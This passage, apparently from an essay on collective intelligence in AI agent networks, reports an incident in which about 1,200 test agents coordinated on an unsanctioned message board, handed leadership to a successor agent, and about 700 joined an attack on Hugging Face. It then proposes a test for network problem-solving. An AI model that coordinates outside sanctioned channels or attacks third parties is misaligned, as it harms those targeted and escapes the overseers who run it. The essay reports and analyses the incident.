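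The clearest case of agents organising themselves was unplanned. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

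That is nearly 60 messages or files per agent, compared with about five posts and comments per agent on Moltbook's home page. The agents in the test all had the same task, so each had a reason to read what the others had found. This supports Li and colleagues' view that the obstacle on Moltbook was a lack of participation. A definite goal had a similar effect on the strangers in DARPA's balloon contest.

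The agents also divided the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy with its own management rules, in which one agent assigned jobs to the others. When the agent that had started the board was running out of computing budget, it passed its accumulated work to a successor, which took over as leader. The group could therefore keep its aim when its leader changed, as a company does.

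This group is closer to a group agent in Christian List's sense than anything on Moltbook. But 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, and the 1,200 were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. The group's aim grew out of a test that OpenAI had set for all of them. The agents' coordination is also not evidence of shared experience. The internet as a whole still has no procedure for choosing a goal, so the single-mind claim remains "not met" for agency.

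The numbers from the incident show that hundreds of agents can coordinate without a human organiser, but not whether one agent with the same computing power would have achieved as much.

### What would count as success

Tomašev and colleagues describe the right kind of evidence, a network that routinely solves problems none of its agents can solve alone, across a wide range of fields. But it is hard to establish that an agent can't solve a problem alone, because a network can succeed just by making more attempts. An agent that solves a certain problem in one attempt out of three has a 1 − (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 98%, chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A network of ten such agents will usually succeed where one agent failed on its first try, even if they never communicate.

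A fair test would begin with problems from several fields with checkable answers, such as open mathematical conjectures whose proofs the program Lean could verify, or faults that engineers have failed to find in large software systems. Each model in the network would first work on the problems alone, with the same tools and total computing power as the whole network, and could make repeated attempts. The network would then try the problems that no model had solved alone. Finally, the experimenters would run the same agents again with messages between them blocked.

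If the network regularly solved such problems, and stopped solving them when the messages stopped, the connections would be having the effect that the forecasters of the 1990s hoped for. None of the studies of Moltbook or of agent teams has found this across many fields. As of late 2026, the performance claim for networks of agents does not meet the standard that Tomašev and colleagues set. The gain in financial analysis is the most promising result so far, and an easy first step would be to repeat that test with the single agent allowed several attempts.
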